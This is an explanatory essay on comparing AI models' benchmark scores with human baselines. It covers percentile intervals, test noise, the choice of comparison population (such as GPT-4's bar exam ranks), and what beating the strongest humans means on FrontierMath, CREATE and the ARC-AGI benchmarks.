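
Psychologists who publish test norms can show sampling error simply by giving every percentile rank an interval. Crawford, Garthwaite and Slick (2009), in *Proposed reporting standards for percentile norms in neuropsychology*, recommend this because a clinician wants to know where a patient stands in the population, not just among the people who provided the norms.

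They also want everyone to handle ties in the same way, preferably by counting half of the tied people. The choice matters most on short tests, where many people get the same score.

*National Norms and Differential Item Functioning Tests of the Parent-Report MFQ*, which covers a questionnaire about children's moods, follows their advice. Its formula for the rank is

100 × (*m* + 0.5*t*) / *N*

where *m* people scored lower, *t* people tied, and *N* people took the test. The researchers calculated the intervals with the Agresti–Coull method, which adds about two imaginary people below the score and two above it before applying the usual formula for a percentage. This prevents the interval from shrinking to nothing when a score is above or below everyone's.

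The method is easy to apply to AI models. A model that outscored 3 of 70 people, with no ties, would have a percentile rank of 4 and a 95% interval from about 1 to 12. A model at the median, with 35 people below it, would have an interval from 39 to 61. In the earlier example of 20 invented test takers, the model with 62 correct answers had a percentile rank of 35. Its interval would be 18 to 57, which includes 50, so the data don't show that the model is below average.

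These intervals cover only sampling error. *UK population norms for the modified dental anxiety scale with percentile calculator* warns against confusing them with intervals for measurement error, which concern the score someone might get on another occasion or with different items. Voncken, Albers and Timmerman (2018), in *Improving confidence intervals for normed test scores*, argue for including both kinds of uncertainty when reporting where a person stands.

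Noise in the human scores also distorts an AI model's percentile rank, because it stretches the whole distribution. A study that gave thousands of people ten items each would produce a very narrow interval around a badly wrong rank. Researchers need to correct the distribution for noise as well as report the interval.

Benchmark developers often report how much a model's score varies between runs, but this leaves out uncertainty about the human scores. *HugAgent* (2025), a benchmark about simulating how individuals reason, estimates that uncertainty by resampling its 54 participants 1,000 times. On a task about how people update their beliefs, the models' intervals reached no higher than 72.7 and the human interval started at 80.9, so the researchers concluded that the gap was real. On a task about inferring people's beliefs, the intervals overlapped and the researchers made no such claim.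 The human intervals came from only 13 people who repeated the test after two weeks, so they aren't directly comparable with the models' intervals.

### More people or more items?

Participants' time is limited, so researchers usually have to choose between testing more people and giving each person more items. The table shows four ways to collect 4,000 answers, which would take about 87 hours at 78 seconds each. It assumes a true average of 75% and a standard deviation of 7.5 points in ability, so the true 5th percentile is about 63%.

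| Design | Average error in the 5th percentile from noise | 95% margin from sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people, 20 items each | 7.8 points too low | ±3.6 points |
| 80 people, 50 items each | 3.6 points too low | ±4.5 points |
| 40 people, 100 items each | 1.9 points too low | ±5.7 points |
| 20 people, 200 items each | 1.0 point too low | ±7.5 points |

If the researchers don't correct for noise, giving each person 20 items is a poor choice even with 200 people. Correcting for it makes a somewhat larger group with shorter tests more attractive, but the correction is itself uncertain when noise accounts for most of the spread. About 80 people with 50 items each is a sensible compromise here. A group of 20 would still have a 36% chance of including nobody from the bottom 5%.

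Oosterhuis, van der Ark and Sijtsma used simulations in *Sample Size Requirements for Traditional and Regression-Based Norms* to examine how the precision of percentile estimates depends on factors such as sample size and test length. They also considered regression-based norms, which use the whole sample to estimate how scores change with characteristics such as age. This approach may require fewer people than calculating separate percentiles for each age group.

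Reporting the number of items per person is easy in any study design and lets readers estimate the noise. *RAIL* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that process sound, reports that 24 people each answered 100 questions from a set of 640. If each question is marked right or wrong, the noise in a person's total score would have a standard deviation of at most 5 points. However, a random sample of 24 people has a 29% chance of including nobody from the bottom 5%, so the data would be better for estimating the median than the ends of a band.

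### Shared items and item response models

Giving everyone the same items removes the luck of drawing an easier or harder set. Suppose 95% of people get each of the easy half of a benchmark's items right, and 55% get each of the hard half right. If each person gets 20 items at random, differences in how many hard items they draw add variation with a standard deviation of 4.5 points to their scores. Using a shared set reduces the total noise from 9.7 points to 8.6, which is useful but doesn't replace a longer test.

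Models should then answer the same set, as Google recommends. For its human comparison, *RAIL* scored models on the same 640 questions that people had answered, and the *Watson & Holmes* players got the same 37 questions as the models.

If people have to answer different items, researchers can use an item response model, which estimates each person's ability and each item's difficulty together. A simple version for multiple-choice tests is

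P(correct) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the person's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *c* is the chance of guessing correctly. With four options, a person with θ = 0 has an 80% chance on an item with *b* = −1 and a 45% chance on one with *b* = 1. Someone who scored 45% on hard items could therefore get the same ability estimate as someone who scored 80% on easy ones, and researchers could calculate percentiles from these estimates instead of from raw scores.

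The method needs enough answers to each item to estimate its difficulty. If 70 volunteers each answered 20 of the 1,168 VisualPuzzles items, each puzzle would get only 1.2 answers on average, which is far too few. Drawing everyone's items from a pool of 100 would give 14 answers per puzzle, which is still few but enough to separate the very easy puzzles from the very hard ones.

A more basic problem is that an item can be easy for people and hard for models. A single ability estimate is misleading for a model that solves deductive puzzles better than most people but often misreads diagrams. Separate estimates for each ability help. The ability scales of Romero and colleagues help in a similar way, by showing a profile of strengths and weaknesses for an AI system or a group of people instead of a single position.

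### Giving the model a test of the same length

Another way to deal with noise is to make the model's score as noisy as the people's scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, compared how well 19 models and 1,667 adults could tell real photographs of faces from AI-generated ones. Each adult judged 20 portraits (10 real photographs and 5 images from each of two image generators), while each model judged 198.

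With so many people, sampling error is small. The 764 participants in their twenties averaged 88.5%, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points. But each participant saw only 20 portraits, so individual scores are noisy. At an accuracy of 88.5%, this noise has a standard deviation of about 7.1 points, while the observed standard deviation in this group was 10.0. Noise therefore accounts for about half of the variance (7.1² is about 50, and 10.0² is 100), and testing more people wouldn't reduce that share.

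OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8% with the three image types weighted to match the human sessions. Comparing this directly with individual people's scores would be misleading, because someone whose true accuracy was 88.5% would get at least 19 of 20 portraits right 31% of the time, and so appear better than the model.

Kim and colleagues therefore drew 10,000 sessions of 20 images from each model's answers, matching the length of a human session and its mix of 10 real photographs and 5 images from each generator. GPT-5.6 Sol's average stays about the same, but its score varies from session to session. Based on its accuracy on each type of image, about 21% of its sessions would be perfect and about 16% would score 85% or lower. Researchers can then compare a session by the model with a session by a person, since luck can affect both scores equally.

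Testing a model on 20 images, as people were, shows how often it would beat a person on a test of that length, but it doesn't remove any noise. To estimate how many people have a lower true accuracy than the model, researchers would have to correct the human scores for noise, which would reduce the standard deviation among participants in their twenties from 10.0 to about 7.0 points. Either approach is reasonable, as long as researchers don't compare a model's score on a long test with people's uncorrected scores on a short one.

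Resampling the answers from one run also misses some of the variation in a model's performance. When Kim and colleagues repeated the benchmark five times with different labelled example images, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1% but scored 84.5% in one run, below the average for people in their twenties. Drawing sessions from all the runs would reflect more of this variation.

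## Which people should the percentiles describe?

A percentile ranks a score only against the people researchers chose to count, so it is ambiguous unless they say who those people are. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a US bar exam, the test that law graduates take to become lawyers. That score was at about the 90th percentile of one group of candidates, the 68th of another and the 45th of a third. Among all American adults, it would probably have been above the 99th, since fewer than 1% of them are lawyers and hardly anyone without legal training could pass.

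### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use, has a multiple-choice half and a written half, each worth up to 200 points. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, for a total of 298. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI put that total at about the 90th percentile and GPT-3.5's total of 213 at about the 10th.

OpenAI gave no source for these two percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to work out where the 90th came from. The organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The best-known substitutes are charts that Illinois released for its own, similar exam until 2019. On the chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

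Most people who take the bar exam in February failed it the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's score is at the 68th percentile among the July candidates.

About 23% of July candidates nationally are also repeating the exam, so Martínez made a separate estimate for first-time candidates. Nobody publishes their full distribution of scores. He assumed a bell curve with an average of 287.6, which is twice the average first-timer's multiple-choice score, and worked out the standard deviation from the pass rate in New York. His percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points, which puts GPT-4 about 0.3 standard deviations above the average:

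(298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30

On a bell curve, that is the 62nd percentile.

Finally, he removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. About 31% of first-timers fall below it, and GPT-4 outscored all of them, so its rank among those who passed is

(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45%

The paper's abstract gives 48% for this group, but its tables and results section give 45%. In Martínez's conversion table, a score of 300 is at the 48th percentile, so 45 is the right figure for a score of 298.

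| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The 15th-percentile estimate for GPT-4's essays is probably a little low. Martínez calculated it by removing everyone with an essay score below 135, as if they had all failed the exam. But some of them would have passed because of good multiple-choice scores, and GPT-4's essays would have scored higher than theirs. If one in ten of the people who failed had written better essays than GPT-4, GPT-4's essays would rank at about the 20th percentile among those who passed.

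According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected Martínez's conclusion. The 90th and 68th percentiles are compatible, because each is roughly right for a different group. The dispute is about which group "test takers" should mean. Martínez has the better argument on that point, because most readers would not guess that the phrase referred mainly to people who had failed the exam before.

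OpenAI described its percentiles as conservative, and its treatment of ties was. GPT-4 got the highest possible mark in AP Biology, an exam for high-school students, and OpenAI reported this as the 85th percentile because 15% of candidates get the same mark. Ties make little difference on the bar exam, which has hundreds of possible scores, but comparing GPT-4 with July candidates instead of February candidates lowers its rank by about 22 percentile points.

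GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 whichever group they are compared with. Martínez puts GPT-3.5 at the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates and GPT-4 at the 62nd. Even on the February chart, GPT-3.5 was at about the 2nd percentile, well below the 10th that OpenAI reported.

The score itself is also uncertain because it depends on the prompt. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test and got 75.6% accuracy, almost exactly the original 75.7%. Accuracy fell to 70.9% with only a request to answer each question, and rose to 79.5% with worked examples in the prompt. Among people who passed, those two scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

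He could not confirm the essay score in the same way. The graders were lawyers on the original research team, who compared GPT-4's essays with sample good answers from Maryland. Official graders use a detailed scoring guide, practise on a shared set of essays until their marks agree, and don't know who wrote each essay. GPT-4's essay score of 140 put it at the 42nd percentile of first-timers. A score of 150 would have put it at the 64th, and a score of 130 at the 22nd.

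### Novices and enthusiasts on the same puzzles

The bar exam groups differ mostly in how many of their members had failed before. The groups in the puzzle benchmark *PuzzleWorld* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) differ in how much they like puzzles, and the gap between them is even wider.

The benchmark has 667 puzzles from Puzzled Pint, a monthly event at which teams solve puzzles that come without instructions. A sheet of musical notes might hide a message in a mixture of binary, Morse code and flag signals, and the solver has to discover this first. The people tested were nine novices, who had no experience of such events, and nine enthusiasts, who had shown an interest in them or been to one or two. Everyone got four puzzles and up to an hour for each.

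| Solver | Puzzles solved | Credit for partial progress |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.8% | 22.1% |
| Novices | 13.9% | 23.1% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 14.2% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.0% | 40.0% |
| Enthusiasts | 44.4% | 51.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better than the novices but solved well under half as many puzzles as the enthusiasts. Someone who had tested only one of these groups could have written either that AI had reached human level on these puzzles or that it was far behind, depending on the group.

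These percentages come from very few attempts. The novices solved 5 puzzles out of 36, and the enthusiasts solved 16. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 6% to 29% for novices and 30% to 60% for enthusiasts. Gemini 3 Pro is therefore below the enthusiasts, but its lead over the novices could easily be luck. Its lead in partial progress is much larger, but that comparison may be unfair. The people wrote only a paragraph to explain each solution, so the AI grader may have missed steps they worked out but didn't write down.

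People who enjoy these puzzles were probably better at them to begin with, since it would be surprising if one or two evenings of puzzles tripled someone's score. If so, "enthusiast" describes a self-selected group more than a level of training, and there is no reason to expect a random novice to score 44% after attending two events.

Li and colleagues also list human experts at 100%, but they did not test any. They assumed a perfect score because the top teams at two Puzzled Pint locations consistently solve all five of an evening's puzzles within two hours. That is a team score, while the novices and enthusiasts worked alone. A typical expert working alone would probably score lower.

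The comparison was last updated in April 2026, and its strongest model is Gemini 3 Pro. It doesn't show where newer models stand, and they may no longer trail the enthusiasts, given the rapid gains on VisualPuzzles.

### Google's choice of educated adults

Google chose its population before testing any models. Its framework is meant to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it associates with having all the cognitive capabilities of humans. The framework divides these into ten abilities:

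- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning
- problem solving
- social cognition

Each AI system would take a varied set of tests for every ability. Google wants the tests to be held out, with developers keeping the questions private so that no system can learn the answers in training. It also wants an independent organization to check the tests and results. A large sample of people would take the same tests with the same instructions and tools. For each ability, researchers would then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms.

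The percentiles would describe a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the US. Google wants a broad sample to capture the full range of human ability. But it limits the sample to adults with this level of education because it also wants to know how systems will cope with real situations, which often require knowledge and skills that people develop fully only as adults and usually improve through formal education.

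The second reason is convincing for abilities like reasoning with numbers or remembering facts about the world. It is weaker for perception, since people can recognize a face or follow a conversation without finishing high school. Leaving out people with less schooling will also tend to raise the human scores. Suppose that 20% of adults didn't finish high school, and that a model at the median of all adults outscored everyone in that group. Among the remaining adults, the model would fall from the 50th percentile to (50 − 20) / 80, or the 37.5th. The real drop would be smaller because many people who left school early would outscore the model.

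Google doesn't say which country or countries the sample should represent. The choice could matter a great deal, because the education requirement would exclude few adults in some countries and most in others. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a similar but less detailed standard. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult", which could mean a high-school graduate or someone with a PhD.

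According to Google, a system that scored above the median on all ten abilities would match the capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each ability separately, but few people would score above the median on all ten. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so (0.5¹⁰). If scores followed bell curves and every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one person in 11. A system that falls below the median on one ability may have an important weakness, but most people also fall below the median on at least one.

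The framework includes profiles of three hypothetical systems but no results from real ones. To get more tests, Google offered $200,000 in prizes in March 2026 through Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. The competition covered the five abilities where Google thought the gaps in testing were largest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

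Three of the framework's researchers later worked on a benchmark that uses people differently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) builds the human reference point into the choice of tasks. Its questions are ones that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and that at least one leading model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a task. A percentile rank would be of little use here because a few careless slips could move a person or a model from the top of the group to the bottom.

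IQ tests, an older kind of test, already provide a profile of real models across different abilities. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) used adapted parts of the WAIS-IV, a standard IQ test whose norms describe the general adult population. Models scored at or above the 98th percentile on verbal comprehension and working memory, but below the 1st on perceptual reasoning, which involves visual puzzles. The exact percentiles depend on how well the norms apply to an adapted test, but the gap is far too wide for one overall percentile to describe these models well.

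### A scale based on everyone in the world

Romero and colleagues want to use the entire world population. On their scales, an item's level is −log_B(*p*), where *p* is the share of that population that would solve it. They have to estimate *p* from tests that only certain people took.

Imagine a mathematics question that 45% of the 15-year-olds in an international study answered correctly. The researchers give a language model the question and its answer, a description of those students, and their success rate. They then ask what percentage of the world's population would get it right, taking into account age, access to education, how much people forget after leaving school, and language. If the model's estimate is 20%, the question's level with a base of 10 is

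−log₁₀(0.20) ≈ 0.70

The scales come from ADeLe, an earlier framework with written rules for rating how much an item demands of each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. A language model applies the rules and gives each item a level from 0 to 5 or more. ADeLe was based on the assumption that each higher level reduced the share of people who could solve an item by a factor of about ten, whatever the ability. Romero and colleagues checked this by comparing the ratings with their estimates of *p*, and found that the factor varied widely. It was about 17 for attention and about 5.1 for knowledge.

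With these bases, about 1 in 133 people could solve a level 3 knowledge item (5.1³), while about 1 in 4,900 could solve a level 3 attention item (17³). An AI system that reached level 3 on both scales would be much more unusual, by human standards, in its attention than in its knowledge. Assuming a base of 10 for both scales would make the two results look equal.

For comprehension, the base was close to 1, meaning that items ADeLe rated as more demanding were barely harder for people. The levels therefore give almost no information about how rare a skill is. For social cognition, higher-rated items appeared slightly easier, probably because there were too few of them.

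No one can check the estimates for the whole world, so Romero and colleagues tested language models on studies with known results. They gave the models the success rate of one subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asked them to predict the rate for all participants. This worked well on ICAR, a public set of reasoning questions. Predictions from five language models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points for assuming that all participants did as well as the subgroup.

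The method worked badly on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. The predictions were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true success rates was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted rates had a correlation of about 0.83, so the language models made the ranking of items by difficulty worse. Romero and colleagues think better models and data could solve this problem, but TIMSS is the more relevant of the two tests, because its participants come from many countries and the aim is to describe the whole world.

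Even the TIMSS check was easier than the real task. The subgroup was always part of the group whose score the language model had to predict, but almost none of the world's population took any of these tests. The errors also grew with cultural distance, which the researchers link to the Western bias of language models.

Small errors matter most for the rare abilities that the logarithm is supposed to distinguish. If the true share is 1% and the estimate is 4%, the item's level drops from 2.0 to 1.4. Errors of three points would make it impossible to tell an item that 1 in 100 people can solve from one that only 1 in 10,000 can solve. On multiple-choice items with four options, guessing alone gives 25% correct answers, so an item's level can't exceed about 0.6 without a correction for guessing.

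The approach still has a big practical advantage because, once the scales are calibrated, researchers can rate the items in a new benchmark without recruiting anyone. For now, the results are better suited to rough comparisons between abilities than to claims that a model performs like one person in 5,000.

### Matching the population to the question

The best reason to compare a model with everyone is that nobody can pick the group to make the model look good or bad. The same population also works for every benchmark, so results on a law test can be compared with results on spatial puzzles. It is the natural choice for general claims about "human-level" AI and for everyday tasks such as recognizing objects or following a story. It is a poor choice for specialist tests. GPT-4 would rank above the 99th percentile of adults on the bar exam, but so would many law graduates who failed it. "Everyone"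 also needs a definition, since the world's population includes toddlers and people who don't speak the language of the test.

Educated adults are a better group for judging whether a model can handle ordinary office work or study. They have had a chance to learn the reading and arithmetic that such tasks require, so a low score is more likely to reflect low ability than a lack of schooling. They are also much easier to recruit than a sample of the world's population. The main objection is that the cutoff is arbitrary. Researchers could require a high-school diploma or a university degree, and the same model would usually rank lower if they required the degree.

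Someone deciding whether to give a task to a model or a professional needs to know how the model compares with trained practitioners, because they are the realistic alternative. A client choosing between GPT-4 and a lawyer doesn't need to know how many failed candidates GPT-4 outscored. Martínez made this argument at a legal training event, according to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*. He considered first-time candidates the most accurate comparison group in general, but thought the most accurate group for judging GPT-4 against actual lawyers was people who had passed. Developers use expert baselines in biology tests for a similar reason, and the thresholds in Google DeepMind's earlier Levels of AGI framework refer to skilled adults.

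However, people who have just passed an exam differ from people who do the job. New lawyers have spent months preparing for the bar exam. A lawyer with 20 years of experience who hasn't studied for it might score lower and still give much better advice. Choosing practitioners as the population won't make up for a test that doesn't resemble the work. Martínez points out that the bar exam covers general principles instead of any particular state's law, and that lawyers don't spend their days answering multiple-choice questions. People also take the exam closed-book, while GPT-4 was trained on a huge amount of text.

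People who chose to sit an exam are a large and motivated group, and they are the right population when candidates compete for a limited number of places. If a university admits the top 10% of applicants, a model's rank among applicants shows whether it would have got in. The bar exam doesn't work like this, because anyone who reaches the pass mark can qualify. GPT-4's score of 298 is comfortably above the pass mark of 270, so we don't need a percentile to tell whether it would have passed.

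The pool of exam candidates can change from one sitting to the next, as the February and July results show, so a model could rise 20 percentile points because the exam attracted weaker candidates. Percentiles from different exams are also hard to compare because different groups take them. The 85th percentile in AP Biology, for example, is a rank among students who chose an advanced biology course, most of whom would outscore the average student their age.

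Researchers who run their own baseline studies can compare a model with more than one population. They can record each person's education, training and experience with similar tests, and publish these details with the individual scores. Readers could then calculate the model's rank among all participants, or among only the graduates or practitioners. The smaller groups would give less precise ranks, so researchers should recruit most heavily from the population their main claim is about.

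## What does it show when a model beats the strongest humans tested?

A model can beat the strongest people in a study and still fall well short of what people can do. "The strongest people" may mean the top 5% of test takers, the best single person, or everyone in the group combined, which are very different standards. When the answer key contains errors, a model can improve beyond a certain score only by repeating them.

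### Four upper reference points

In the invented group of 20 people who each answered 100 four-option items, the 95th percentile score was 91 and the best person scored 94. If at least one of the 20 chose the listed answer on every item, the group's panel score is 100. If the answer key is also wrong on three items, someone who knew the right answer to everything would score 97.

| Reference point | Score | Model scoring 92 | Model scoring 95 | Model scoring 98 |
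|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 91 | Above | Above | Above |
| Best individual | 94 | Below | Above | Above |
| Solver who is always right | 97 | Below | Below | Above |
| Panel score | 100 | Below | Below | Below |

The model with a score of 95 beat each person in the group but not the group as a whole. The score of 98 is more suspicious than impressive, because a model can reach it only by giving the key's answer on at least one item where the key is wrong. The key may have been in the model's training data, the model may have made the same mistake as the person who wrote the item, or it may have matched the key by chance.

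Panel scores need particular care on multiple-choice tests. If 20 people guessed at random, at least one of them would choose the listed answer on about 99.7% of four-option items (1 − 0.75²⁰). A score of 100 from a panel of that size is therefore no evidence of ability. Panel scores mean more when people have to produce an answer, such as a number or a drawing, because guesses are rarely right, but the scores still rise with the size of the panel.

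### Eight teams on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of 300 mathematics problems. The easiest are at advanced undergraduate level, and the hardest are difficult even for winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a competition the group held to get a human baseline. The competition took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on March 30, 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*.

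Epoch AI compared OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium reasoning setting, with about 40 exceptional undergraduates and subject experts in eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the web and write code but couldn't use generative AI.

| Solver | Score | Problems solved out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 4.4 |
| o4-mini | 22% | 5 |
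| Top of the usual team range | 26% | 6 |
| All eight teams combined | 35% | 8 |

o4-mini solved about half a problem more than the average team, about one fewer than the best team, and three fewer than the teams combined. It solved no problem that every team had missed. The test had only 23 problems, so the 95% confidence interval for o4-mini's score runs from about 10% to 42%, which is too wide to show whether it was better or worse than any of these three standards.

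An average team is a demanding reference point, because four or five people can share the work. But no team had experts in all four of the advanced areas tested, so the average probably understates what a fully qualified team would do. The combined score overstates it, because people get eight attempts at each problem and the model gets one. Epoch AI considers 20% to 30% a reasonable human range for these problems.

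Repeated attempts help models too. On the harder problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six out of 48 in each of two runs, but eight different problems across both. A fairer comparison with the combined teams would have given o4-mini eight attempts.

The competition also had a larger share of research-level problems than the full FrontierMath benchmark, about 70% compared with 40%. Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the full benchmark's mix, which raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same method predicted 37% for o4-mini, which scored 19% on the full benchmark. If the method inflated the human scores by the same factor, the corrected scores would be about 15% and 27%.

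In 2025, Epoch AI concluded that models were not yet clearly superhuman on FrontierMath but probably would be by the end of the year. By late 2026, the best models score well above 52%, the highest of these human estimates. But those scores are from the full benchmark, and no team of people has attempted all of it. Running current models on the same 23 problems would be a more direct test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the harder set, along with their solutions, so the best evidence about its models comes from the problems it hasn't seen.

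### Puzzles that only people or only models solved

Two solvers with similar total scores may succeed on different items. *CREATE* (Yang, Jangra and Muresan, 2026) shows this with puzzles in which three photographs share a hidden connection. In one puzzle, the photographs show a grasshopper, a sidecar and a screwdriver, and the answer is "cocktail" because each is also the name of a drink.

The researchers gave 80 of these puzzles to 25 people. Each person tried 16, with up to three attempts per puzzle, and five people tried each puzzle. Eleven models answered all 80.

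| | At least one model solved it | No model solved it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person solved it | 30 | 26 |
| No person solved it | 9 | 15 |

The people collectively solved 56 of the puzzles, and the models collectively solved 39. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 26 (32.5%). It missed 34 puzzles that at least one person solved, and solved four that no person did.

Whether Opus did better than people depends a lot on the reference point. The average person solved 22.8%, which Opus beat by about 10 points. Its lead over the median person was larger, since 13 of the 25 people solved no more than two of their 16 puzzles, putting the median at 12.5% at most. But the five strongest people did better than Opus, averaging about nine out of 16 (56%), and the best solved 12 (75%). The panel score was 70%, lower than the best individual's score because that person faced only 16 of the 80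 puzzles.

The nine puzzles that only models solved aren't necessarily beyond human ability. If one person in five could solve a puzzle, all five people who tried it would fail about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). One of the nine shows a hook, a cross and a jab, all boxing punches. The people who tried it suggested "fishing" and "sewing", but many others would surely get it.

The two panels also had different numbers of guesses per puzzle. The five people had three attempts each, for up to 15 guesses, while the 11 models had one guess each. On 22 of the 39 puzzles that the models solved, only one model succeeded, so the model panel's score also depends heavily on how many models were in it.

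Opus's score also depended on the prompt. When Yang and colleagues explained in the prompt that each picture had a second meaning, Opus solved 52.5%, close to the average of the five strongest people. When they replaced the pictures with the words, it solved 90%.

### The 100% human score on ARC-AGI

The first benchmark in the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI series is the set of coloured-grid puzzles on which online workers averaged 64.2%, although a panel of about ten people could solve nearly all of them. LeGris and colleagues also found that over 90% of the puzzles had at least three solvers, so the panel's high score doesn't depend on one person's luck on each puzzle.

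Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, introduced a harder set of puzzles and tested 407 people in person. Participants received at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. They succeeded on 62% of 13,405 attempts. Yet every puzzle in the finished benchmark was solved by at least two people, and ARC Prize's leaderboard lists a human panel at 100%.

The panel was bound to score 100% because the researchers kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two attempts. This rule lets in some very hard puzzles. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle and nine people try it, at least two of them will succeed about 26% of the time.

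A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, estimates how an average participant would do on the 120 puzzles used to score AI models. Nine or ten people tried each puzzle and about 4.8 solved it, so the average score is about 53% or lower. Chollet and colleagues report higher averages of 66% and 75%, depending on how they combine the results, but the post argues that easier training puzzles raised these figures.

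According to ARC Prize, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. That is far above the average participant but below the panel. How it compares with the best individual is unknown, because nobody appears to have attempted all 120 puzzles under test conditions. Two people did attempt all 100 private puzzles in the original ARC-AGI, and they scored 97% and 98%.

The highest possible score on ARC-AGI-2 is also uncertain. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* suggests that some puzzles may have two or three equally good answers, in which case even an ideal solver would sometimes miss the listed one. The post predicted that no system would ever score above 95%. GPT-6.2's score is equivalent to 115 of the 120 puzzles, one more than 95% would allow, so ambiguity is probably less common than the post suggested.

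Scores on the original ARC-AGI look more like they have reached a ceiling. ARC Prize lists ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between June and November 2026 that scored exactly 98.5%, and none from that period that scored higher. The test set has 100 puzzles, so each of these models missed the equivalent of one and a half. If they all missed the same ones, those puzzles are probably either exceptionally hard or faulty. Until someone checks which, the difference between 98.5% and 100% means little.

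### Counting actions on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaced the static puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public who played games they had never seen, with one attempt at each.

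As with ARC-AGI-2, at least two people beat each game that made it into the benchmark, so the organizers describe it as 100% solvable by humans. But individual players finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, across the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one of the games finished it, while only two of the 12 who tried another did.

The benchmark doesn't just count finished games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for each completed level as

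(*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is a human baseline number of actions and *a* is the number the model took. If the baseline is 20 actions, a model that takes 40 gets 25%, and one that takes 25 gets 64%. A model that beats the baseline can get at most 115% for a level. Later levels count more, and in a game with six levels the last one has six times the weight of the first. The total score can't exceed 100%.

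The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize later switched to the median player on each level because a lucky run could set an unreasonably tight standard. The change could raise a capable model's score considerably. If the second-best player took 20 actions and the median player took 30, a model that took 30 would have scored 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

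The new baseline is the median of the people who completed the level, not of everyone who played. If an even number completed it, the baseline is the slower of the two in the middle. Most players never complete a hard level. For the last level of three public games, the table shows where the baseline player ranks among everyone who played, counting those who didn't finish as worse.

| Game | People who tried | People who finished | Place of the baseline player | Baseline player's percentile rank among all who tried |
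|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 6th | 40 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 4th | 67 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 2nd | 83 |

A score of 100% doesn't show that a model beat the strongest humans tested. A model could score 100% by matching a slightly below-average player on the first game and a strong one on the third. A model that needed half as many actions would also score 100%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more useful evidence. In September 2026, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Comparing Astra with the best human on each level would show whether it also beat the strongest players. The action count includes only moves in the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without adding to its total.

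Astra's score depended heavily on its harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages the model's memory. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model keep notes, and 99.9% with an adapter that also preserves the model's earlier reasoning. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that widely shared comparisons set the 99.9% against the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard harness.

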